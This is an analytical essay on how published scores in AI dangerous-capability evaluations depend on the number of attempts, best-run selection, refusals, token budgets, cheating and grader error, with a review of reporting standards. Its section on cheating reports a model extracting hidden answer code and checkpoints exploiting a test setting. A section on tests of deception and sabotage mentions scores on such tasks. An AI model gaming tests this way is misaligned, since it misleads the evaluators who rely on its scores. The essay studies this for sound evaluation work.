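In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that it averaged four attempts at each of 477 software problems, so a reader can widen the interval for that score by 15%. The card doesn't state the number of attempts per question for OpenAI's own biology tests. If OpenAI made only one, the bootstrap would have produced an interval of zero width, which looks the same on a chart as no interval.

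### Choosing the best run

If a tester runs a whole test several times and publishes the highest score, the published figure rises with the number of runs even though the model stays the same. The size of the effect follows from the distribution of a single run. Let F(x) be the chance that one run solves x questions or fewer. The chance that all of t independent runs do so is F(x)^t, and the expected number of questions solved in the best run is

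Σ [1 − F(x)^t], summed over x = 0, 1, …, Q − 1

For a model with a 30% chance on each of 22 targets, this gives:

| Complete runs | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 49% |

The best of ten runs would be expected to solve ten of the 22 targets, the same as Astra's published result. The published score alone would not reveal whether OpenAI picked Astra's best run, and the match doesn't mean that it did. The gain from picking the best run is smaller when targets differ in difficulty, and it disappears if the model always solves some targets and never solves the rest.

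For larger tests, where run scores roughly follow a normal curve, the best of two runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean. This gap grows to 1.16 standard deviations for the best of five runs, 1.54 for the best of ten and 1.87 for the best of twenty.

Picking the best run favours models whose scores vary more, which can reverse a ranking. SecureBio ran its virology test ten times on each model for the GPT-5 card. The reported mean was 42.0% for o3, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 41.4% for gpt-5-thinking, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. But the expected best of ten runs is 43.4% for o3 and 44.0% for gpt-5-thinking, so a table of best runs would probably have put gpt-5-thinking first.

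Scores are also hard to compare when a report doesn't say whether each one is a mean or the best of several attempts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.4 a mean score of 0.56 on sabotage tasks and a best-of-ten score of 0.74. OpenAI says GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88, but doesn't say which kind of score the 0.88 is. The gap between the models is 0.32 if it is a mean and 0.14 if it is a best-of-ten score.

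Reporting the best result makes sense when a developer wants to show that a capability is absent, because if the best result is below the threshold, so are the others. On the protein-mutation test, a version of Astra trained not to refuse scored 0.35, and OpenAI compared the standard model's higher score of 0.40 with the threshold. The number of runs still matters, because twenty runs that all stay below a threshold are much stronger evidence of absence than two.

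Testers can also introduce selection bias when they choose the questions. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI replaced its old hacking challenges, which models had mostly mastered, with 63 that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. OpenAI says it ran GPT-5.3-Codex with "high compute" but not how many attempts the model had at each challenge. If it had only three, it would have failed all of them 12.5% of the time on a challenge it normally solves half the time. GPT-5.3-Codex would then score higher if retested on the same 63 challenges, so part of a later model's apparent improvement would come from the older model's bad luck in the first test.

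### What OpenAI's cards state

Between 2025 and 2026, OpenAI's cards became less complete on some of these points. Like the o3 card, the GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 cards describe the measure for the hacking challenges ambiguously but give n (16) and k (12). The GPT-5.6 card gives neither n nor k, only a score of 96.7% for Sol.

If the 96.7% score is pass@1, Sol succeeds on nearly every attempt. If OpenAI was still using pass@12, Sol's pass@1 could be as low as about 25%. Both results would be above the High threshold as OpenAI applies it, but Sol would be much less useful in the second case to an attacker who must succeed on the first try.

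The table compares wording from four cards. CVE-Bench is a public test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, SRE-Bench is a test of reverse-engineering compiled programs, and "CTF" (capture the flag) refers to the hacking challenges.

| Card | Test | Wording on attempts | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Hacking challenges | "We run 16 rollouts for each CTF exercise, recording the pass@12 metric" | pass@12, possibly after selection |
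| GPT-5, August 2025 | 108 protocol questions | None | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 15 simulated networks | "a pass denotes at least one successful trial" | Solved at least once in 16 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | CVE-Bench | "pass@1 over 3 rollouts" | pass@1 |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | 63 hacking challenges | None | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | CVE-Bench | "pass@1 over 3 rollouts" | pass@1 |
| Astra, September 2026 | 322 virology questions | None | Unclear |
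| Astra, September 2026 | SRE-Bench | "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials" | pass@4 or the best of four runs |
| Astra, September 2026 | Sandbox Bench | "Astra succeeds on 10 of 22 targets" | Unclear |

The CVE-Bench entry is the best of these. OpenAI states the number of attempts and the measure, and reports that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. It also explains that it chose pass@1 because the flaws are fairly simple and it wants to know whether a model finds them consistently, without the repeated attempts that a defender might notice. OpenAI doesn't state the number of attempts for its own biology tests in the text of any of these cards.

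OpenAI has also stopped explaining its intervals at the start of the capability section. The GPT-5 card repeats the o3 card's paragraph on bootstrap intervals, including the warning that they can be too narrow. Three months later, the capability section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) opens without that paragraph, as do the corresponding sections for GPT-5.4 and Astra. Readers can no longer learn from the introduction how OpenAI calculated any error bars in these cards' charts.

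The omission is odd because OpenAI still gives these details elsewhere in the Astra card. A caption for the test of deliberate underperformance gives the number of questions, the number of attempts per question and the type of interval. OpenAI also plots the attacker's success rate against the number of attempts for one test of Astra's resistance to misuse. The same kind of plot for Sandbox Bench would have answered every question raised about it above.

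### Working back from the decimals

A reader can sometimes recover part of the missing information from the score. If every attempt is either right or wrong, the score must be a whole number of successes divided by the total number of attempts, so only certain percentages are possible. With one attempt at each of 60 questions, a model can score 61.67% or 63.33%, but nothing in between. The psychologists Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed this check for averages in psychology papers and called it the GRIM test.

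To apply it to a score:

1. Choose a possible number of attempts per question, starting with one, and multiply it by the number of questions.
2. Find the range that rounds to the published score. A score of 55.78% covers 55.775% to 55.785%.
3. Multiply both ends of the range by the total number of attempts, and look for a whole number between the results.
4. If there is none, that number of attempts is impossible under simple right-or-wrong scoring. Try the next one.

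Astra's score of 55.78% on 322 virology questions can't come from one attempt per question, because it would require between 179.60 and 179.63 successes, and there is no whole number in that range. Two, three and four attempts per question are ruled out in the same way. Five attempts would fit, because the range is then 897.98 to 898.14, which includes 898 successes in 1,610 attempts. The refusal-adjusted score of 63.11% is also impossible with one to four attempts per question but fits five, with 1,016 successes.

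For OpenAI's four High-level biology tests, the check gives:

| Test | Questions | Astra's score, raw and refusal-adjusted | Fewest attempts per question that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78%, 63.11% | 5 |
| Protocol questions | 108 | 41.36%, 45.37% | 3 |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.33%, 90.00% | 1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44%, 63.46% | 7 |

OpenAI has not confirmed any of these inferences from the published figures, and some are stronger than others. Five attempts is a reasonable guess for the virology test, because two unrelated percentages would both fit the same number of attempts, from one to five, only about 5% of the time. Ten or fifteen attempts would also fit. For the tacit-knowledge test, the scores equal 38 and 54 out of 60, which suggests a single attempt. If OpenAI had made three attempts, the total number of correct answers behind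 each score would still have been a multiple of three, giving two whole-number scores out of 60, about one time in nine.

The result for TroubleshootingBench probably has an explanation other than seven attempts, because seven is an unusual number to choose. A percentage unrelated to the number of questions would fit some number of attempts from one to seven 28% of the time, so the match may be a coincidence. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 48.0% on the same test fits no number of attempts below six, which makes a one-off typing error less likely.

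OpenAI may have left some questions out. With five attempts per question and two questions missing, 373 successes in 770 attempts would give Astra's 48.44%. But the adjusted score of 63.46% equals 99 out of all 156 questions, and no whole number of successes in 770 attempts gives that score, so OpenAI would have had to calculate the two scores from different totals. Partial credit for incomplete answers could also produce a score that matches no whole number of successes. The check shows only that the published score doesn't match the simplest description of the test, a few attempts at each of 156 questions, each marked right or wrong.

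The same check can show how a developer handled missing results. In the GPT-5.4 card, GPT-5.2 Thinking has a combined pass rate of 47% on the simulated networks, which matches 7 out of 15. But OpenAI's table has results for only 11 networks, and the model passed seven of them. OpenAI therefore seems to have counted the four without results as failures. The pass rate on the 11 networks with results was 64%.

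Knowing n, the number of attempts per question, can also show how many questions a model solved at least once. One of OpenAI's tests asks models to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. OpenAI describes the scoring as pass@1, and the best model scored 8.33%. With 20 questions, that score is possible only if n is a multiple of three, unless there were hundreds of attempts at each question. The simplest case is n = 3, with five successes in 60 attempts. The model would then have solved between two and five of the problems at least once, or 10% to 25% of the test.

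GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.7% on the 63 hacking challenges can't be a simple count of challenges solved, since 61 out of 63 is 96.8%. An average over attempts would need at least ten attempts per challenge to give that score. The old procedure, pass@12 from 16 attempts, could also give it. For example, Sol could have failed two challenges on every attempt, solved one on exactly two attempts, and solved each of the other 60 on at least five. The score is therefore consistent with a pass@1 near 97% or one much lower.

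The check stops working when the total number of attempts is large. Once there are 10,000 attempts, every percentage with two decimal places is possible. The limit is 1,000 attempts for percentages with one decimal place and 100 for whole percentages.

A Wilson interval can still be useful on small tests that inform a decision. One of OpenAI's tests for AI self-improvement has models find 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 out of 41, which is consistent with a single attempt at each bug. If Astra did make only one attempt per bug, the Wilson interval is 63–88%. OpenAI writes that the score is below its threshold for High capability, but the text gives neither the threshold nor the number of attempts, so a reader can't tell whether the upper end of the interval is also below the threshold.

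## How prompts, tools, budgets and refusals change a score

Even when a system card states the number of attempts, the score depends on how the tester set up the model. Before the test, the tester chooses a version of the model, a prompt, a set of tools and a limit on how long the model may work. Afterwards, the tester decides how to mark refusals, cheating and doubtful answers. Several of these choices can move a score by more than the width of its interval.

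### Model version and safeguards

A developer usually has several checkpoints of a model during testing, which are copies saved at different stages of training. Outside testers may receive an earlier and sometimes weaker checkpoint than the public does. The later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated company network twice as often as the earlier one, although ten attempts with each were too few to rule out chance.

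Safeguards usually lower a score on dangerous questions, because the model declines to answer or a separate program blocks the answer. Testers therefore try to switch them off. SecureBio ran its capability tests of Astra without OpenAI's production classifiers, the programs that do the blocking. For its Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model:

| Test | Standard Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
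|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of protein mutations (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the third. Chance could explain differences this small, but training a model not to refuse may also change its abilities, so a helpful-only model's score isn't necessarily higher.

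A comparison between two models is fair only if both are helpful-only versions or both are standard ones. SecureBio tested whether models could rebuild published biological AI models from the papers describing them. Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. OpenAI doesn't say which version of Sol was tested. If it was the standard one, refusals could account for part of the gap.

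The same version can also perform differently depending on who runs it. A hosting company may compress a model to save memory or limit how much text it can take in, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This guidance, from nine countries and the European Union, recommends running a few questions first and checking that the results roughly match the developer's own. Developers make configuration mistakes too. OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, nineteen days after publishing the Astra card because it had misconfigured the original runs.

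### Prompt and answer format

In the o3 card, OpenAI used a single-choice version of SecureBio's virology test, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling that hid a real improvement.

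The harder format makes a correct guess much less likely. With four statements, a random guess is right 25% of the time if the model is told that exactly one is correct. If one or more could be correct, there are 15 possible answers with four statements and 1,023 with ten.

If SecureBio ran both models on all 322 questions, and the questions are independent, the interval for the nine-point gap runs from about 1.5 to 16.5 points. The gap is probably real, but the answer format may not be its only cause, because the o3 card used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and SecureBio ran the later tests itself.

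The format also affects comparisons with people. SecureBio's virologists averaged 22.1% in the harder format, so comparing a model's single-choice score with that figure makes the model look better than it would in a like-for-like comparison. Reed and colleagues plot Gemini 2.5 Pro's single-choice score against the virologists' result, though they point out the mismatch in a note.

A protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring shows how much a model can gain from knowing the format. The model chose among five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to the target, but OpenAI didn't tell it how many were right. Some interim checkpoints inferred that only one was right from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, and the threshold was 30%. Astra scored 0.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. If only an exact answer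 earned credit, both did worse than they would have by guessing one protein at random, so their scores may be a poor measure of what they know about proteins.

Testers usually try several prompts, and a better prompt raises the score. But keeping the highest-scoring prompt also inflates the score through luck, as picking the best of several runs does. With ten equally good prompts, each tried once on 108 questions, the best score would be up to about seven percentage points too high on average.

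To avoid this, the Network recommends trying out prompts on one set of questions and computing the final score on another. It suggests starting with 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the score. On a 108-question test, that leaves 22 to 32 questions for the score and widens the margin from about 9 points either side to 17–21. The Network says the number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage, so a tester with few questions might do better to tune on similar questions from elsewhere.

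### Tools and agent software

In many hacking and research tests, agent software passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Better software usually raises the score by letting the model keep notes, recover from errors or check its work. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Changing the software alone can have a smaller effect. For example, METR's move to a different system cut o3's time horizon by only about a sixth.

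The rules for submitting answers also affect scores. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at each task and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In five of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, or a partial score on the medical test. In the other five, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

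Allowing more than one submission raised scores by 6 to 17 points. The smallest gain was on a set of hard mathematics problems, and the largest was on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

On the right-or-wrong tests, AISI counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct. A pass@1 computed this way includes many tries, so it is closer to an ordinary pass@k and is relevant only to an attacker who can check each answer. When AISI rescored the attempts made without feedback, counting only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks.

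### The token budget

Most tests stop an attempt after a set number of tokens, commands or hours. A tight limit lowers the scores of recent models more than those of older ones.

AISI tested how the token budget affects success rates, using 71 hacking tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When a conversation neared the model's context limit, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks in that study were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

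AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases frontier models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which shortens the estimated doubling time by more than a third. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

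A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first because they need more tokens, and a time horizon depends heavily on those tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens that any model had needed with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens.

AISI also reports that all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measured the slope at the end of each curve as

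[score at the full budget − score at half the budget] / log₁₀(2)

and counted a model as still improving if this was at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough. The cumulative curve also can't fall, because a solved task stays solved. The change in time horizons is better evidence that the budget matters.

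When AISI raised token limits beyond the largest budgets in common use, scores rose by about 12 points on both the mathematics problems and Humanity's Last Exam, but by about one point or less on two software benchmarks and HealthBench. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work. It ran no tests on biological weapons. Scores on written biology questions may level off early, as they did on HealthBench, or keep rising, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam.

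A tester with a fixed number of tokens must also choose between one long attempt and several short ones. Splitting the budget into ten attempts raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% for a single attempt to 61% for pass@10. On the mathematics problems, it raised the average only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse. One long attempt may therefore score higher than a pass@12 from short attempts.

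### Refusals

A tester can count a refusal as a failure, leave the question out, or count it as a success. OpenAI publishes the lowest and highest of the resulting scores for its High-level biology tests. If r is the raw score and a the refusal-adjusted score, both as fractions, a reader can calculate the score without the refused questions as

r / (1 − (a − r))

For Astra, this gives:

| Test | Refusals as failures | Refusals left out (calculated) | Refusals as successes | Threshold |
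|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 63.33% | 86.4% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.78% | 60.2% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Protocol questions | 41.36% | 43.1% | 45.37% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.44% | 57.0% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

How refusals are counted changes the result only on the tacit-knowledge test, which covers practical details that rarely appear in print. Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused 16, so it falls below the threshold if refusals count as failures and above it under either of the other rules. The calculated score for TroubleshootingBench is less certain because OpenAI may have used different totals for the two published scores.

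SecureBio excluded refused questions in its own run of the virology test and got 57.8%, about two points below the 60.2% calculated from OpenAI's figures. The gap could come from the model, since SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, or from the setup or chance. The 57.8% is not comparable with either 55.78% or 63.11%, because refusals were handled differently for each score.

Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. That may be wrong if it refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones. Counting refusals as successes avoids this assumption, but a model that refused everything would then score 100%. OpenAI says Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to this. A rising refusal-adjusted score is therefore poor evidence of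 growing ability. Where refusals are common, running a helpful-only model is better than either adjustment. The text of the card gives no helpful-only scores for these four tests.

### Cheating

Models sometimes get credit without doing the task as intended. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's 50% time horizon in three ways:

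| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The interval around the lowest estimate excludes both of the others, and the interval around the middle estimate excludes the lowest. Discarding attempts makes the result especially uncertain because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that affect the curve most.

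METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of Sol's abilities. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success makes the horizon too long if it couldn't. According to Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, so even Sol's rank among models depends on how METR counts cheating. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend when it concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement.

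METR believes that the agent software's prompts and the exact wording of the task also affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might produce more honest attempts, and the choice of marking rule would then matter less.

Cheating is harder to define in hacking tests, because an unexpected way into a system can still work. On ExploitBench, Astra received credit after exploiting a different flaw from the one it had been given. ExploitGym, another benchmark in the Astra card, would have marked that as a failure, because it uses a second model to check that the attack used the intended flaw. ExploitGym's rule is better for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw. An estimate of what an attacker could do should count other attacks that work on the real target, but not shortcuts that exist only in the test environment.

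### The grader

Mistakes in marking can move a score either way. If the grader wrongly rejects a fraction f of correct answers and wrongly accepts a fraction e of incorrect ones, a model with true score s will on average receive

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)e

With f at 10% and e at 2%, a true score of 60% becomes 54.8%, and a perfect model scores 90%. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true score by subtracting e from the observed score and dividing the result by 1 − f − e.

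OpenAI found a ceiling of this kind in SEC-bench Pro, a test with 183 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. The public grader couldn't always trace an attack to the right source files. For Astra, OpenAI added a second AI agent that reviews the attempt and checks whether repairing those files stops the attack. OpenAI also changed the scoring of ExploitBench and its own software for running the test, which it says raised scores slightly. It doesn't give the size of either effect in the text, so a reader can't separate the effect of the scoring changes from the improvement in the model.

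The Network advises testers to compare an automatic grader with human judges on a representative sample. The error rate estimated from that sample is also uncertain. If people recheck 100 correct answers and find that the grader rejected 10, the Wilson interval for its false-rejection rate is about 5% to 17%. The Network also mentions prediction-powered inference, which combines automatic and human marks. In its simplest form, the tester takes the average automatic mark on all the answers and adds the average difference (human minus automatic) on the rechecked sample. The interval then reflects the uncertainty in both averages.

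### Why an interval doesn't cover the setup

The gap between a published score and what an attacker could achieve with the model has two parts:

(observed score − expected score in this setup) + (expected score in this setup − attainable score)

The bootstrap estimates how large the first part might be. That part averages to zero and shrinks as the tester adds questions and attempts. The second part, like the ten-command limit in the login-page example, is the same in every attempt, so it doesn't cause variation in the data.

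When a tester's setup understates what a model can do, more data can make the confidence interval more misleading. Suppose a model would succeed on 40% of tasks with the best available setup, but on only 30% with the tester's. With one attempt at each of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval would include 40% about 89% of the time, because it is so wide. With 100 tasks it would include 40% only 45% of the time, and with 500 tasks less than 1% of the time.

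AISI's May 2026 estimates of hacking time horizons have the same limitation. AISI drew bands around the estimates by resampling tasks and runs 1,000 times, but every run was capped at 2.5 million tokens, so no resample could include a success that needed more. The bands extended far upwards for the newest models only because those models had solved nearly all the longest tasks within the cap.

Refusals have a similar effect. If Astra made one attempt at each of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, the interval around its raw score is 51–74%. The upper end is below the 80% threshold, so a developer who followed the rule for intervals without accounting for refusals would confidently but wrongly conclude that Astra is below the threshold.

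### Whether the statistics are still worth doing

These results suggest the objection that careful error bars measure the smaller source of error. On the tacit-knowledge test, sampling error is about 12 points either side, but the treatment of refusals changes the score by 27 points. METR estimates that its choice of tasks often shifts a time horizon by a factor of two, whereas the treatment of cheating changed Sol's by a factor of more than 20. On this view, a tester with a spare week should use it for better prompts and longer runs, and a precise interval may only give readers false confidence.

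The objection is right about the size of the errors, but a tester needs statistics to tell which setup is better. Suppose new agent software raises a model's score from 10 to 13 out of 22 targets because the model hits four new targets and misses one it hit before. If the two setups were equally good, those five changed results would split at least that unevenly 37.5% of the time. A tester who judged setups by such differences would mostly be responding to chance, and might discard a useful tool after one bad run.

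When AISI compared feedback with no feedback, feedback appeared to increase the gain from repeated submissions on all five benchmarks, but its effect on eventual success was statistically significant on only two. Apparent gains therefore need checking, and AISI's elicitation protocol asks researchers to set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. In its March study with Irregular, AISI said its samples were large enough to show that bigger budgets help but too small to estimate success rates precisely.

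How precisely a score needs to be measured depends on how much changing the setup might still move it. If the margin of error from sampling is 5 points and an untested tool could plausibly add 20 points to the score, testing the tool is more useful than running another hundred attempts in the same setup.

### Testing several setups and what it costs

Evaluators can run the test under several setups to see how far the score moves. In AISI's March study, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 71 tasks under one setup would cost about $3,550. Irregular's attempts cost under $1 for easy challenges and close to $100 for a few hard ones.

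Testing every combination of two options for each of eight choices (version, safeguards, prompt, tools, budget, refusals, cheating and grader) would take 256 setups and cost about $900,000 at AISI's average. But four of these choices need no new attempts. A tester who keeps full records can re-mark the same attempts with a different grader or a different rule for refusals or cheating. The records also show how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded, so one set of long attempts gives the score at every smaller budget. This assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a tighter limit, which may not be true if the prompt tells it how much it can use.

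That leaves 16 combinations of version, safeguards, prompt and tools, which would cost about $57,000 to test. Changing one choice at a time from a baseline requires only five setups and costs about $18,000, but it can miss choices that matter more in combination. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the larger budget added 15.5 points when the model received feedback and 8.3 when it didn't.

Whether results from several setups need a statistical correction depends on the claim. A developer who says that a model stays below a threshold in every setup tested should check that the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the threshold in each of them, but needs no further correction. If the model truly reaches the threshold in one setup, the upper limit for that setup has at most a 5% chance of falling below it. A developer who says that the model reaches the threshold in at least one setup does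 need a correction, because every extra setup is another chance for the model to score high by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of setups.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop raising the budget. Irregular proposes calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost tends to fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the budget where cost per success is lowest, to avoid overspending. That is a sensible way to estimate what an attack would cost but a risky stopping rule for a safety test, because an attacker who needs only one success may be willing to pay more. AISI is also working on a stricter rule, under which testers would raise the budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

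## What a report should state and how a reader can check it

Readers of an evaluation report often don't know how many attempts the model made, which version ran or when the software cut it off, although the tester knows these facts and could state them in a few lines. STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025, lists the details to report for tests of chemical and biological capabilities.

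### What STREAM asks for

The standard has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues revised after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point for meeting some further requirements as well. Seven criteria cover statistics and setup:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
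|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | How many different questions the model faced | If these are a subset, the size of the whole test and how the tester chose them |
| Summary statistic | The most suitable one, such as the mean or maximum | A reason for the choice, and figures in text, a table or a labelled chart |
| Uncertainty | An interval with its level (such as 95%), or a standard error | The number of runs, and figures in text, a table or a labelled chart |
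| Model version | Which versions ran, and whether one matches the released model | If none does, an estimate of the difference in ability |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether the tester tried to get round them | How hard the tester tried, or why they didn't |
| Elicitation | A list of methods, covering prompts, sampling, tools and agent software | Details, including token or time limits, temperature and how the tester developed the prompts |
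| Other test conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary statistics for each, or a reason for not testing any |

Only full credit requires the number of runs, so a developer can earn half a point for an interval that readers can't interpret. An interval from redrawing attempts is too narrow, and readers need n to know by how much.

McCaslin and colleagues also let the tester choose the type of interval, and encourage an explanation only if the method is unusual. They don't ask the tester to say whether attempts or questions were redrawn. In the invented 20-question test from earlier, the interval was 10 points wide under one choice and 40 points wide under the other, and either would satisfy the criterion.

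Their sample wording also omits the method used to calculate the interval. It gives a mean of 47.3% from ten complete runs, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample gives a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If that is the variation between runs, ten runs give a margin of 1.96 × 8.2/√10, or 5.1 points, almost the same as the example's 5.2. The interval would then cover only chance variation between attempts. The best run in the example scored 68.8%, seven more correct answers than the average, which implies a test of about 32 questions. Allowing for the choice of questions would raise the margin to about 8 points.

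A single "run" can also include several attempts at the same question. In a sample description of elicitation, the tester generates five answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest score, and tries up to three more times on questions that scored badly. If the tester calls this procedure one run, that run includes up to eight attempts at a question, and the score is closer to pass@8 than to pass@1. A report should state the number of attempts per question separately from the number of runs.

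Results under other conditions are most useful if the tester changes one thing at a time. In the sample table for this criterion, better agent software raises the score from 47.3% to 52.6%. The next row reaches 63.7%, but it uses a larger budget and also reports the best of five runs instead of the mean, so a reader can't tell which change produced the extra 11 points.

STREAM covers only what a developer writes in a single document, so a figure that appears in a separate paper about the test doesn't count. It also measures only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it completely. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

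### What three model reports contained

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available that spring. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, then met with a third to settle disagreements. The team sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them.

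The 28 criteria come to 23 when each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automatic marking, counts as one. For each criterion, Reed and colleagues recorded the best grade that any test in the three reports had earned. Sixteen criteria were met at least partly by at least one test, and eight of those were met fully. No test met the other seven even partly. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation, an example question, or the specific results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

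The figure of 16 combines the best parts of three reports, and no single test met nearly that many criteria. The best-described test in the o3 report, the set of protocol questions, at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied. The best-described tests for Opus 4 and Gemini met 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but left out the experts' scores, which the other two companies reported without intervals. When Reed and colleagues compared Gemini's results with expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The original report showed only that the model had improved on earlier Gemini models.

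The audit was small, and all three auditors had a stake in the standard because they had helped write it. They looked only at tests of chemical and biological capabilities, in three reports from one season, all published before STREAM existed. They acknowledge that reasonable people might grade some criteria differently. The finding on elicitation is the most secure, because it held for every test in all three reports.

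OpenAI's later cards contain less detail about attempts and intervals than its o3 card. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and that may be true overall.

### A survey of 100,000 results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined far more results in much less depth. Their database covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks of all kinds and 101,843 results (the main text has 101,955). They sorted the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, and checked whether each came with the minimum information a second team would need to rerun the test. That minimum is the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, plus, for an agent test, the software that ran the test, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.

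At least one of these details was missing for 96.5% of the combinations. The token limit was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. None of the agent tests had a plan or limits. For 180 model-benchmark pairs reported by both a developer and an outsider, the outsiders' records contained an average of 16.6% of the basic details, and the developers' records contained none.

These figures describe a shared database, which Reuel and colleagues filled from standard testing software, public leaderboards and community contributions. A temperature setting given in the appendix of a system card may never have been added to it, so the figure of zero for developers could understate how much they report. The minimum details don't include the number of attempts, n, so the survey doesn't show how often reports omit it.

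Only 1.8% of the pairs had results from more than one party. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues apply that cut-off to tests of any size, so some of the gaps are probably due to chance. If a model had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on a 100-question test, its scores on two runs would differ by more than five points about 44% of the time. Nobody can tell which gaps are due to chance without knowing the number of questions and attempts behind each score.

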